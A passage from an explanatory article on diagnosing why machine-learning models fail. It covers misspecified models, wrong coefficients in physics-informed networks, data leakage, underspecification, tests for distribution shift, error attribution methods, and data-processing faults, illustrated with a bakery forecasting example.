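| One adjustable rate | 1 | 0.00703 |
| Small network that outputs the rate | 49 | 0.00703 |
| Larger network that outputs the rate | 241 | 0.00703 |
| Physics-informed network | 8,578 | 0.00694 |

An ordinary curve fit with no network gave the same estimate as the single adjustable rate. All these estimates were about 30% too low, although the data contained no noise.

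Agreement is stronger evidence here than between seeds of a large network, because a problem with one unknown is easy to solve completely. Fock calculated the minimum of the squared error directly and got 0.00703, so the least-squares estimators had found the best fit possible with a single rate. When Fock allowed each wave its own rate, the model recovered all three rates almost exactly, which showed that the assumption of a single rate had caused the error.

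The econometrician Halbert White analysed this situation in 1982. As data accumulate, a wrong model's estimate settles on the pseudo-true value, the setting that minimises the model's average loss, rather than on the truth. In Fock's experiment this value is 0.00703.

A smaller example shows where such values come from. Suppose y = x², but an analyst fits a straight line through the origin, y = wx. The least-squares slope w is the sum of x·y divided by the sum of x².

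```
x = 1, 2       w = (1 + 8) / (1 + 4)       = 1.80
x = 3, 4       w = (27 + 64) / (9 + 16)    = 3.64
```

The arithmetic is correct for both slopes. Each is the slope of the line that best fits its own set of points, so the result depends on where the analyst took measurements. If y were really 2x, both sets would give a slope of exactly 2.

Developers can therefore test the method without knowing the true answer, by fitting the same model to separate parts of the data and comparing the results. Fock divided the measurements into four equal periods. The estimated rate fell from 0.0093 in the first to 0.0066 in the last, because the waves fade at different speeds and their mixture changes. With the right model, the expected estimate is the same in every period. But the estimate can also drift because the real coefficient changed, so this test alone can't distinguish a method error from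 a change in the environment.

The physics-informed network differs from the others because its objective includes the heat equation and the conditions at the ends of the bar and at the start, while the least-squares estimators only fit the measurements. The minimum of its objective is therefore different, about 1.3% lower. Fock did not calculate that minimum independently, so the case against the method is less complete for this network than for the others.

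### Why a good fit does not reveal the error

Developers who looked only at prediction error could easily miss a rate that is 30% too low. In Fock's experiment with slightly noisy measurements, the model's error was 1.36 times the typical size of the noise. When the noise rose to 7% of the signal, the model's error was smaller than the noise, but the rate was still about 30% off. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, does not help because each part is a random sample of the same measurements and so leads to the same pseudo-true value.

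The leftover errors can still contain a clue. Let r be the error at one measurement, σ² the average squared error, and χ the amount by which the prediction changes when the rate changes slightly. Fock uses a classical test, also due to White, which averages this quantity over all measurements:

```
d  =  [ χ² (r²/σ² − 1)  +  r × (curvature of the prediction in the rate) ] / σ²
```

If only random noise is left, the errors are about as large where the prediction is sensitive to the rate as they are elsewhere, and d averages to zero. A wrong model tends to leave larger errors in particular places. In 30 simulated datasets, the test flagged the correct model once and the single-rate model all 30 times.

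The test flagged only 2 of 30 datasets when the wrong rate belonged to a wave too weak to measure, no more than it flagged for a correct model. Fock therefore adds a separate calculation of how precisely the measurements could determine that wave's rate. The test also missed one kind of omitted term at one strength, flagging 2 of 30 datasets, though it flagged all 30 at higher strengths. The comparison across periods flagged every dataset at the strength the test had missed. Noise that is correlated over time caused false alarms. All the results come from one equation with a known solution.

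Unfinished training can also cause a model to fail the test. A network with the right equations whose training had stopped too early failed on 30 of 200 datasets, while a direct fit of the same equations failed on only 4. If a network fails and a direct fit to the same data passes, the problem is more likely to be the optimiser than the equations.

### A wrong coefficient written into the equation

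Fock's models had to learn the rate, but engineers more often enter a coefficient into the equation before training, and they may use the wrong units or an outdated value. If they do, the network solves the wrong equation, and its loss can be as low as it would be with the right coefficient.

*Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (McShannon and Dietrich, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated fluid in a box with a sliding lid. Coefficient errors of 5% to 100% changed the solution by 26% to 71%. Networks with the wrong coefficient had training losses of 0.0071 to 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for networks with the correct one.

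The finished network nevertheless contains enough information to recover the coefficient. Suppose the equation says that A − νB should be zero everywhere, where ν is the coefficient and A and B are quantities that developers can compute from the network's output. They evaluate both at many points and find the ν that fits best:

```
ν  =  (sum of A·B) / (sum of B·B)

A = 0.16, 0.29, 0.61      B = 1, 2, 4
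ν = (0.16 + 0.58 + 2.44) / (1 + 4 + 16)  =  3.18 / 21  =  0.151
```

If the documents for this network give a value of 0.10, somebody probably trained it with 0.15. The calculation takes one evaluation of the network and needs no retraining or measurements. In the fluid example, the coefficient enters through the Reynolds number, which is higher for less viscous flow. For networks documented as using 100 but trained with 150, the method recovered values between 149 and 152.

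McShannon and Dietrich also measured how small an error they could detect in Burgers' equation, a simple model of flow with shocks. When the networks were moderately trained, the rule wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct ones. It flagged every network with a coefficient error of at least 2% and 9 of the 12 with an error of 1%. The recovered value is less reliable when poor training leaves a network further from satisfying its own equation. The thresholds would have to be measured again for another equation.

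The method compares the coefficient in the network with the one in the documents, so the network will pass if both have the same wrong value. The simple formula also requires the coefficient to multiply one part of the equation, as ν does above. In a further experiment, the coefficient also determined part of the network's design. When only the equation had the wrong value, the method recovered about half of the discrepancy. When the equation and the design had the same wrong value, neither the recovered coefficient nor the network's remaining error revealed mistakes of up to 2%.

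### Comparing with a simple benchmark

A benchmark model is often the easiest test of the whole method. The bakery's developers could forecast tomorrow's sales as the average of the last three days. If this also gives about 40, recent recorded sales are already low, and the cause is more likely to be the data or the world than the network's design. If it gives 190, the developers should look for what the network does differently. The benchmark may still be wrong, because a three-day average doesn't account for a public holiday tomorrow.

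The benchmark also shows whether the opaque model is worth using. In *Hedging with Neural Networks*, Ruf and Wang (2020) trained a network to hedge options. A bank that has sold a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price, can offset much of the risk by holding some of the shares. The Black–Scholes formula gives the standard fraction to hold, called the delta. If the delta is 0.5, a bank that has sold calls on 100 shares should hold 50. For put options, which give the right to sell, the bank sells shares short instead.

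The network's average squared hedging error was much lower than the textbook formula's, but simple linear regressions improved on the textbook by a similar amount. An even simpler rule multiplies the textbook hedge by 0.9 for calls and 1.1 for puts, so the bank in the example would hold 45 shares. According to Cohen and colleagues, this rule beat 14 of 16 models, including all the neural networks, when the bank adjusted its hedge daily, and all 16 when it adjusted every two days.

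The fixed multiples work because share prices and volatility tend to move in opposite directions. When the price rises, volatility usually falls, which makes options cheaper. A call therefore gains less than the textbook predicts, and the bank needs fewer shares. A put loses more than predicted, so the bank needs a larger bet against the shares. The network seems to have learned this effect and little else useful.

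Ruf and Wang's later results are less favourable to the fixed rule. They compared 13 regressions and three networks on two sets of market data. The table shows how much each approach reduced the average squared hedging error compared with the textbook formula when the bank adjusted its hedge daily.

| Approach | S&P 500 options | Euro Stoxx 50 options |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiples, 0.9 and 1.1 | 14.8% | 13.6% |
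| The three networks | 16.8% to 18.9% | 5.2% to 13.1% |
| Best regression | 18.9% | 18.7% |

On these figures, the fixed rule beats all three networks in the European data and loses to all three in the American data. It beats only 3 or 4 of the 16 models in either market, so the count of 14 is weak evidence. The results still show that the networks did no better than the best regressions, though the European differences may be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues add that the tests covered a single period at a time and ignored transaction costs. A network might do better in a task where today's trade affects the cost of tomorrow's.

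### The validation scheme: leakage

A good score on held-out data can still mislead because of leakage, which occurs when a model receives information that it would not have in real use. For example, the bakery's inputs might include the number of paper bags each shop used, which the chain records only at the end of the day. Forecasts for past days would look excellent, but the network would fail on future days because the bag counts would not exist yet.

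Leakage can therefore look like a change in the environment. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of test cases and 20% of cases in use. If the error rate on the old data is 19% once the leakage is removed, leakage accounts for 9 of the 10 points, and the environment may hardly have changed.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews of research that used machine learning and sorted the leaks into eight types. The reviews reported errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. The share of papers affected ranged from 11 of 58 in a review of software engineering to all 62 in a review of radiology. The reviewers did not sample science at random, so the total shows that leakage is widespread but not how common it is overall.

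Kapoor and Narayanan then reproduced studies that predict civil wars, a field where complex models seemed to be far better than logistic regression. Every paper that claimed this failed to reproduce because of leakage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than decades-old regressions. They found that nobody could have detected the errors just by reading the papers, so a diagnostician needs the data and code. They propose that researchers fill in a standard form explaining how they ruled out each type of leakage.

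Splitting the data at random can easily cause a leak. Ruf and Wang show that a faulty split greatly exaggerates the advantage of neural networks in hedging. Many options trade on the same day, so a random split puts some of a day's options in the training data and others in the test data. If share prices rose that day, a model can learn this from the training options and use it on the test options. In real use, the bank must choose its hedge before it knows the day's outcome.

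To make the leak visible, they created a daily index from random numbers. The index was unrelated to the market, but it had the same value for every option on a given day, so it identified the day. They tested it on simulated prices for which the textbook hedge was close to the best possible.

| Split and inputs | Network compared with the textbook hedge |
|---|---|
| By date, ordinary inputs | About 2% worse |
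| Random, ordinary inputs | About 3% better |
| Random, with the meaningless index | About 7% better |

On real S&P 500 data, the network's apparent advantage was about 19% when the data were split by date and about 29% when they were split randomly and the index was included as an input. With the split by date, adding the index made the results worse, as expected for a useless input.

Other developers can copy this test by giving each day, shop or patient a random number and adding it as an input. If the number improves the test score by more than chance would, the split is probably leaking. They can then split by date, or keep all the records of each shop or patient on one side, and measure how far the score falls. The test would miss the leak from the bakery's paper bags, because that leak is in the input itself. To catch that kind, someone has to check when each input value became available.

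### When the data do not settle the answer

Even a sound objective and clean data may not determine the model's output in the surprising case, because equally accurate models can disagree on it (underspecification).

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made the problem widely known with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on stress tests, which used images with changes such as altered contrast or coarser pixels. They found the same pattern in models that detect eye disease, which had similar accuracy on photographs from familiar cameras but varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

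They also used epidemics to show that the problem can occur without a neural network. In a standard model, infected people infect others at rate β and recover at rate γ. When few people have had the disease, cases grow at rate β − γ.

| β per day | γ per day | Early growth per day | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 68% |

With these illustrative numbers, two models fit the early case counts equally well. Optimising the fit to those counts can't distinguish the models, but a doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can choose between them.

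Later work suggests that the size of the problem depends partly on how far training has gone. McShannon and Dietrich found that, after moderate training on Burgers' equation, networks with the correct coefficient differed more from one another across seeds than from networks with a coefficient that was 50% too high. After further training, the wrong coefficient made a larger difference than the seed, though the two ranges still overlapped. Some disagreement between seeds may therefore come from unfinished training rather than underspecification.

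The bakery's developers can look for underspecification by comparing their own runs with different seeds, once they have checked that the networks have about the same error on held-out days. Suppose five networks forecast 40, 95, 150, 180 and 210 for the surprising evening. Past sales support all five about equally, so the forecast of 40 depends more on the choice of seed than on anything the network learned about the shop. Averaging the five gives 135, which may be no better if the shop will sell either about 40 loaves or about 200. The developers need information that the training data lack, such as sales from another shop whose road the council once closed.

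## Testing whether the environment changed

If the bakery's developers test the training and the method and find no fault, the world outside the shop may have changed. They then need to find out whether the data changed and whether that change caused the forecast of 40 loaves. Finding a change doesn't show that it caused the forecast, because data change all the time and most changes barely affect a model's answers.

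### Comparing old data with new

A two-sample test compares old data with new data and calculates how often chance alone would make them differ as much. For a single numerical input, analysts often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At every value, it compares the share of old data at or below that value with the share of new data at or below it, then uses the largest gap between the two shares.

For example, the developers might compare the number of customers before ten o'clock on 100 old days and 100 recent ones. If 50 or fewer people came in on 10% of the old days and 35% of the recent ones, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is at least 0.25. If nothing had changed, samples of this size would produce a gap above 0.19 only about 5% of the time. This calculation treats the days as independent, but a rainy week makes neighbouring days alike, so the true rate of false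 alarms is higher.

An image has thousands of inputs, one or more for each pixel. Analysts can test each input separately with a stricter threshold, as the bakery chain did for its 200 shops, or they can compress the images first. For example, they can run the existing classifier on the old and new images and test only its outputs. With ten classes, this leaves ten probabilities to test instead of thousands of inputs.

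Analysts can also train a second model, called a domain classifier, to tell old examples from new ones. They train it on half the examples and test it on the rest. With equal numbers of old and new examples and no change, it should be right about 50% of the time. On 200 test examples the standard error is 3.5 points, so an accuracy of 58% is good evidence of a change. Analysts should remove inputs such as the date, which would let the classifier separate the two periods perfectly even if nothing else had changed.

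In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. They changed the new images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing some images of one class. For three of the methods, the table gives the share of these changes that each detected.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the existing classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
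| Compare the raw pixels, one at a time | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Comparing the existing classifier's probabilities worked best overall, and developers already have that classifier. Detection depended heavily on the size of the change. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected mild noise in only 10% of trials. With ten images, it missed four out of five changes across all kinds. The bakery's developers have just one surprising evening, which is too little for a two-sample test, so they can only check whether that evening's inputs are unusual or wait for more evenings.

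Some changes these tests detect are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which were supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The evidence was overwhelming, but the difference did not noticeably affect accuracy. In another experiment, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The tests detected the change, but the classifier remained as accurate as before.

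To find out whether a change is harmful, they suggest labelling the examples that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, and measuring the original model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this meant labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the examples.

### What unlabelled data can and cannot show

With a strong assumption, analysts can estimate how the outcomes changed without seeing any of them. Recall the pneumonia classifier that flagged 0.1% of patients after its training in August and 5% in January. Say that it flags 60% of patients who have pneumonia and 0.04% of those who do not. If q is the share of patients with pneumonia, then:

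```
share flagged  =  0.60 × q  +  0.0004 × (1 − q)

August:     q = 0.001               share flagged = 0.001
January:    share flagged = 0.05    q = (0.05 − 0.0004) / (0.60 − 0.0004) = 0.083
```

The estimated rate is 8.3%, which fits the suspicion that the true rate was above 5%. For more than two classes, Lipton and colleagues do the same calculation with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. They prove that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow, even if the classifier is inaccurate, as long as it responds differently to different classes. If it flagged sick and healthy patients equally often, the calculation would divide by zero.

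The estimate can be imprecise when a class is rare. If the developers measured the 60% on only ten patients with pneumonia, its standard error is about 15 percentage points. Using 75% instead of 60% lowers the January estimate to 6.6%, and using 45% raises it to 11%.

The method assumes label shift, meaning that pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did before. If the clinic had instead bought a new X-ray machine that produces darker images, the classifier might flag 5% of patients even though the share who were ill had not changed. The calculation would still give 8.3%, and the unlabelled images might not reveal the mistake.

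A change in how inputs relate to outcomes can be impossible to detect from unlabelled data. Suppose a lender receives the same mix of applications in two possible worlds.

| | Share of applications | Defaults in world A | Defaults in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Irregular income | 50% | 20% | 40% |

The applications are the same in both worlds, so anything analysts calculate from them is the same too, including the model's predictions and a domain classifier's accuracy. Analysts therefore can't tell the two worlds apart by collecting more applications. Fifty known outcomes from people with irregular incomes would help a great deal, because the difference between the worlds is 20 points and the standard error would be about 7.

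Loan outcomes can take months to arrive, but a bakery learns its sales every evening. The developers can also replace the last few days' sales in the network's inputs with typical figures and run it again. If the forecast rises from 40 to 195, the low forecast depended on the recent figures, but the developers still have to find out whether customers really stayed away.

### Dividing the error between two changes

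Once outcomes are available, analysts can measure how much each change contributed to a rise in error. For example, a model might once have had an error rate of 5% on easy cases, which made up 80% of the total, and 25% on hard cases, which made up the other 20%. Now half the cases are hard, and the model errs on 35% of those because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

```
Before:   0.8 × 5%  +  0.2 × 25%   =    9%
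After:    0.5 × 5%  +  0.5 × 35%   =   20%
```

To divide the 11 points, an analyst can change the mix and then the relation, or the relation and then the mix.

| Order | Error after one change | Points due to the mix | Points due to the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, then relation | 15% | 6 | 5 |
| Relation, then mix | 11% | 9 | 2 |
| Shapley average | | 7.5 | 3.5 |

The new mix alone adds 6 points and the new relation alone adds 2. The other 3 points arise only when both changes happen, because the additional hard cases, which are 30% of all cases, also have the extra 10 points of error (0.3 × 10 = 3). Whichever change comes last in the calculation is credited with those 3 points. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors, averages over both orders and so splits the 3 points equally.

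The order also matters in the earlier example, where a model's error rose from 19% to 26%. Changing the mix first assigned 3 points of the increase to the mix and 4 to the relation. Changing the relation first swaps those numbers.

The Shapley average is a reasonable convention, but it does not measure how much a repair would reduce the error. Restoring only the old relation would lower the error from 20% to 15%, a drop of 5 points rather than the 3.5 given by the Shapley average. Restoring only the old mix would lower it to 11%, a drop of 9 points rather than 7.5.

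These figures are also averages, while the diagnosis may concern one wrong answer. Of every 35 errors per 100 hard cases, about 25 would have occurred under the old relation. If the change added errors without removing any, it caused the other 10, so the chance that it caused any particular error on a hard case is about 29%, unless the developers know more about that case.

### Comparing the inputs that both periods share

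In practice, cases do not arrive with the labels "easy" and "hard", and some new cases may resemble nothing in the old data. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the old and new relations only on inputs that are common in both periods. They construct an intermediate distribution that gives the most weight to those inputs, then measure the model's error in four steps:

1. the old inputs with the old relation
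2. the shared inputs with the old relation
3. the shared inputs with the new relation
4. the new inputs with the new relation

The weights come from a domain classifier. With equal numbers of old and new examples, each old example is weighted by the estimated probability that it is new, and each new example by the estimated probability that it is old. An example that obviously belongs to one period therefore gets little weight.

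For the easy and hard cases, the shared distribution is about 68% easy and 32% hard. The error rises from 9% to 11.3% when the mix shifts to the shared distribution, to 14.5% when the relation changes, and to 20% when the mix shifts from the shared distribution to the new one. The changed relation therefore accounts for 3.2 points and the changed mix for 7.8 (2.3 + 5.5). This is close to the Shapley average, but the two methods measure slightly different things and need not agree.

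In experiments on predicting employment from census data, Cai and colleagues created some of the changes themselves so they could check whether the method identified the right kind of change. The table breaks down the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Training data and new data | More of the hard familiar cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, then Maryland, with education left out | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
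| Only people aged 25 or under, then everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, then everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The standard errors range from about 0.3 to 1.3 points, so the largest figure in each row is well beyond what chance would explain. Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, with no training data from Maryland. For the model trained only on younger people, collecting data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

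When the training data merely contained too many young people, giving more weight to the older ones raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. This was enough even though the largest figure in that row is for unfamiliar cases, which would normally suggest collecting new data. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases is somewhat arbitrary.

The result also depends on how the analyst describes the inputs. Another experiment used models that identify land use from satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the new ones from 2016 or later. Instead of the raw images, the experiment used each network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its answer.

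| Training method | Two input terms together | Changed relation | Total loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.44 | −0.04 | 7.40 |
| Training that makes old and new features look alike | 1.74 | 5.29 | 7.03 |

The special training made the features from the two periods harder to tell apart, as intended. But it did so partly by making the relation between those features and the correct answer less stable, and the total loss hardly changed. The images and their labels were the same in both experiments, so a finding that the relation changed between the periods partly reflects the features.

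### Attributing the error to causal mechanisms

Knowing only whether the inputs or their relation to the outcome changed is a coarse diagnosis when a model has dozens of inputs. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) divide the data-generating process into mechanisms, each of which produces one variable, or group of variables, from its direct causes. In a hospital, for example, a patient's age might influence their vital signs, and both might influence survival. The method estimates the model's error for every combination of changed and unchanged mechanisms, then uses Shapley values to divide the overall change in error among the mechanisms.

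The estimates come from reweighting the old data. In the easy and hard example, to change only the mix, we multiply the weight of each old hard case by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and that of each easy case by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted error is 15%, as before. To change only the relation, we multiply the weight of each hard case the model got wrong by 0.35/0.25 = 1.4 and that of each hard case it got right by 0.65/0.75 = 0.87, which gives a weighted error of 11%. With real data, classifiers estimate these ratios. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of mechanisms, so large problems need an approximation.

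The method assumes that analysts know which variables cause which and have recorded all of them. It also assumes that the mechanisms can change independently of one another, and that every value in the new data was possible in the old data, because reweighting the old data cannot produce cases that never occurred in it.

The causal assumption matters even with only two variables. Suppose a model predicts y as half of x. In one world, x causes y, and the average of x rises from 0 to 2. In another, y causes x, and the average of y rises from 0 to 2. With the noise levels that Zhang and colleagues use, the average squared error rises by exactly 1 in both worlds. The rise should be attributed to x in the first world and to y in the second, but we can't tell from the rise alone which world we are in.

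They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. To create a known change, they removed many older patients from the Midwestern data. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). The score worsened by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

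Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data improved performance in the South by 10.8%. This worked better than training on the South's data alone or on both sets combined, because there were only 250 patients from the South. The experiment confirms that age contributed to the problem, but not that age accounted for 29.5% of it, because nobody knew the correct share.

In a second case, linear models used features from a ready-made network to identify tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. The method attributed most of the loss of accuracy between hospitals to changes in the images rather than in the relation between images and labels. This fits earlier work in which adapting models to unlabelled images from the new hospital improved them. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the image causes the label, because pathologists label what they see. Assuming instead that the tumour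 causes the image would change which mechanisms are compared and what the result means.

### Changes that affect only some cases

If a hospital model's accuracy falls from 85% to 83%, the cause could be a fall of 20 points among a tenth of the patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents SHIFT, a method for finding such subgroups. The user chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest fall in accuracy that matter. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a subgroup whose accuracy seems to have fallen and the rest to test whether it did, because the worst of many subgroups will look bad by chance in the data used to find it.

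In simulations where a change affected only one subgroup, SHIFT had 8,000 examples from each period. It detected a changed relation in 56% of trials and changed inputs in 94%. The better of two general-purpose tests detected these changes in 26% and 46% of trials, respectively.

If SHIFT finds a harmed subgroup, it then tests whether a change in just one or a few inputs could explain the harm. It lists an input as a possible explanation when the test fails to rule it out. This is sensible for a shortlist, but with a small dataset, many inputs may stay on the list only because the test is weak.

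The SHIFT researchers trained a model on Nebraska census data to predict who has public health insurance. When they applied it in Louisiana, its accuracy was 13.7% lower overall and 19.4% lower for one subgroup, about half of the people there. A change in demographic inputs was a possible explanation, so they compared a full retraining with an update that used only those inputs and applied only to that subgroup.

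| Model | AUC for everyone | AUC in a subgroup that full retraining harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained for everyone | 0.730 | 0.418 |
| Updated only where SHIFT suggested | 0.748 | 0.664 |

The original model's AUC was 0.692. The two updates' confidence intervals overlap in both columns, so the targeted update may not actually be better. In practice, its advantage is leaving the model unchanged where it still works.

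### When the model changed as well

A surprise often follows an update that replaced the old model with one trained on newer data, so both the data and the model have changed. If the old version is still available, the bakery's developers can run it on the inputs from the surprising evening. If it also forecasts 40, the update is unlikely to be the cause. If it forecasts 190, the update changed the forecast, although the newer version may be right.

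Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, study a related problem, in which a new model must still work on the original data. An example is a hospital that updates a model for new scanners but continues to treat patients with the old ones. They derive an upper limit on how much the error on the original data can change:

```
change in error, up or down
    ≤   how much each model's error on fresh data differs from its training error
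     +  how far the two models' outputs differ on the new data
     +  how sensitive the models are to their inputs  ×  how far the inputs moved
     +  allowances for limited data
```

Each term suggests a different remedy. A large difference between the models' outputs suggests unstable retraining, while a large movement of the inputs suggests that the new data are too far from the original. But the terms give only an upper limit. They could add up to 15 points when the error has not changed at all, so they don't show how much each problem contributed to the error. The derivation also assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stayed the same.

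In one experiment, Anjidani and colleagues adapted a model trained on real photographs to paintings and compared two methods of choosing which paintings to label. With the first method, as the number of labels rose from 50 to 250, the measured distance between the two sets of images fell from 0.177 to 0.098, but the difference between the models' outputs rose from 28 to 67 and the change in error on the original photographs grew from 3.35 to 4.48. Tracking only the distance would have given the impression of improvement. The second method, which they present as more stable, reduced the change in error from 5.82 to 5.11, which was still worse than the first method's 4.48.

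They also used a simplified score to predict which of 20 candidate models adapted to sketches would do harm on the original photographs. The score separated harmful from harmless updates perfectly at the threshold they report, with an AUC of 1.00. A baseline that uses only the model's confidence had an AUC of 0.98, so this result is weak evidence that the extra calculation is worthwhile.

### Unseen inputs and missing variables

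Reweighting fails when the old data contain few cases like the new ones. If only one of 1,000 old cases was hard and half of the new cases are, that one case gets a weight of 500. The estimated error is then 50 percentage points higher if the model got that case wrong than if it got it right. If no old case was hard, reweighting can't estimate the error on hard cases at all.

Cai and colleagues' method avoids extreme weights by putting such cases in the third term, for unfamiliar inputs. That term measures how much these cases hurt the model's performance but does not explain why. They may always have been difficult or may have become so recently, and no comparison can show which, because nobody recorded outcomes for them in the earlier period. The bakery has the same problem if the council has never closed a road outside one of its shops before.

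Missing variables can turn one kind of change into another. Suppose 80% of graduates and 60% of other people have jobs in both an old and a new region, but graduates make up 25% of the old region's people and 50% of the new one's.

| Recorded inputs | Old region | New region | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 65% of people of a given age have jobs | 70% | The relation changed |
| Age and education | 80% of graduates and 60% of others | 80% and 60% | Only the mix changed |

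Both descriptions are correct for the data they use. Cai and colleagues knew which variable was missing in their Maryland experiment because they had removed it. In an ordinary diagnosis, a large term for the changed relation may be the only hint that a variable is missing, and people who know the subject have to guess what it is. The problem is worse for Zhang and colleagues' method, which assumes that no relevant variable is missing.

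### Data-processing faults that look like a change in the world

The SHIFT researchers also studied a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly after going home. They trained it at a university hospital and applied it at one that serves mainly poorer patients, where its accuracy was 6.1% lower. SHIFT identified the number of emergency-department visits as the leading explanation for both the change in inputs and the change in how inputs relate to readmission.

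The two hospitals' data-extraction procedures counted emergency visits differently, which could easily be mistaken for a difference in how patients at the second hospital use emergency care. After the researchers corrected this, SHIFT no longer detected a significant fall in accuracy from changed inputs in any subgroup. They suggest that when a variable appears under both headings, its definition may have changed, so investigators can start by checking that.

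*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains why such faults make the standard methods unreliable. It gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, more of them will probably leave. But if the software fails to match some users with their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros, the data show the same drop even though those users are no more likely to leave than before.

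They compared two common ways of estimating a model's current performance without new outcomes. One reweights old users to resemble the current data, which assumes the users changed. The other, optimal transport, alters the old users' recorded values but keeps their outcomes, which assumes the recording changed. The table gives the average error in estimating the F1-score, a measure of classification performance that ranges from 0 to 1.

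| What really happened | Assume no change | Assume the users changed | Assume the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is true. When it is false, the estimate is worse than assuming that nothing changed.

Their remedy is to recreate both kinds of change on old data with known outcomes. If age is now missing for 60% of users, the developers delete it for 60% of the old users and fill the gaps as the live system does. They reweight the old users to match the current ones, using only inputs that the fault did not affect, and measure the model's performance. They then repeat the test without the fault to estimate how much a repair would improve performance.

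| Data, with faults that cause missing values | Assume no change | Reweight only | Recreate the fault only | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve public datasets | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Music subscribers | 13.5 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

The figures are average errors in estimating accuracy, in percentage points. Doing both was usually best, but for loan defaults, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1-score.

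They also followed the music model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6, a failure to match users with their profiles affected many records, but repairing it would have helped little. A fault in the payment data looked smaller but mattered more. In week 8, performance fell sharply as the share of users leaving nearly doubled, and the method did not detect it. Outcomes arrive after 37 days, so such a change can go undetected for more than a month.

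In all of these experiments the developers knew which faults had occurred, except when the researchers deliberately hid some of them. Finding the fault is a separate task. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing a map of how each quantity in a system depends on others, from events in the world to the final decision. Investigators start at the surprising quantity and work backwards, looking for the point where an output changed although its causes did not. For example, if young users listen less than older users and their share has grown, total listening can fall even though each age group behaves as before. Investigators would then look for the reason the share of young users grew.

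Investigators first identify which part of the system is responsible, such as the data processing or the model's server, and then which individual component. They look for an outside cause only after ruling out internal faults. The proposal includes an illustration but no experiment, which is common in this field. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies on the responsible operation of machine-learning systems and found that relatively few had evaluated their methods in realistic conditions.

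One possible result on the map is "cannot determine". It applies when a quantity has changed, the internal checks have found no fault, and no known outside cause explains the change. For the bakery, the tills and the upload would appear to work and the council would have no record of a road closure, yet recorded sales would have collapsed. The cause could then be an undiscovered fault or an unrecorded event, and someone would have to visit the shop.

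## What looking inside the model adds

In the tests so far, developers change the network's inputs or training, then check its outputs. Interpretability tools try to show what happens in between. A good one could give the bakery's developers a first clue like the one a wrong sign gives in a readable model, possibly without retraining.

### Which inputs mattered

Input attribution divides an output among the inputs. The simplest version uses the gradient, which here means how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose the bakery's network behaves like this formula for the shop in question:

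```
forecast  =  0.9 × recent daily sales  +  0.1 × sales on the same day last year

usual evening:        0.9 × 200  +  0.1 × 200  =  200
surprising evening:   0.9 × 30   +  0.1 × 130  =   40
```

Recent sales account for 153 of the missing 160 loaves, and last year's sales for the other 7. For an image, the attributions form a heatmap, called a saliency map, of the pixels that mattered most.

Attribution is most useful for finding method errors, because it can expose a model's reliance on something irrelevant. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) mentions networks for reading X-rays that relied on writing on the image, which indicated the type of X-ray equipment, instead of the medical content. Attribution can't show why the bakery's recent sales were low.

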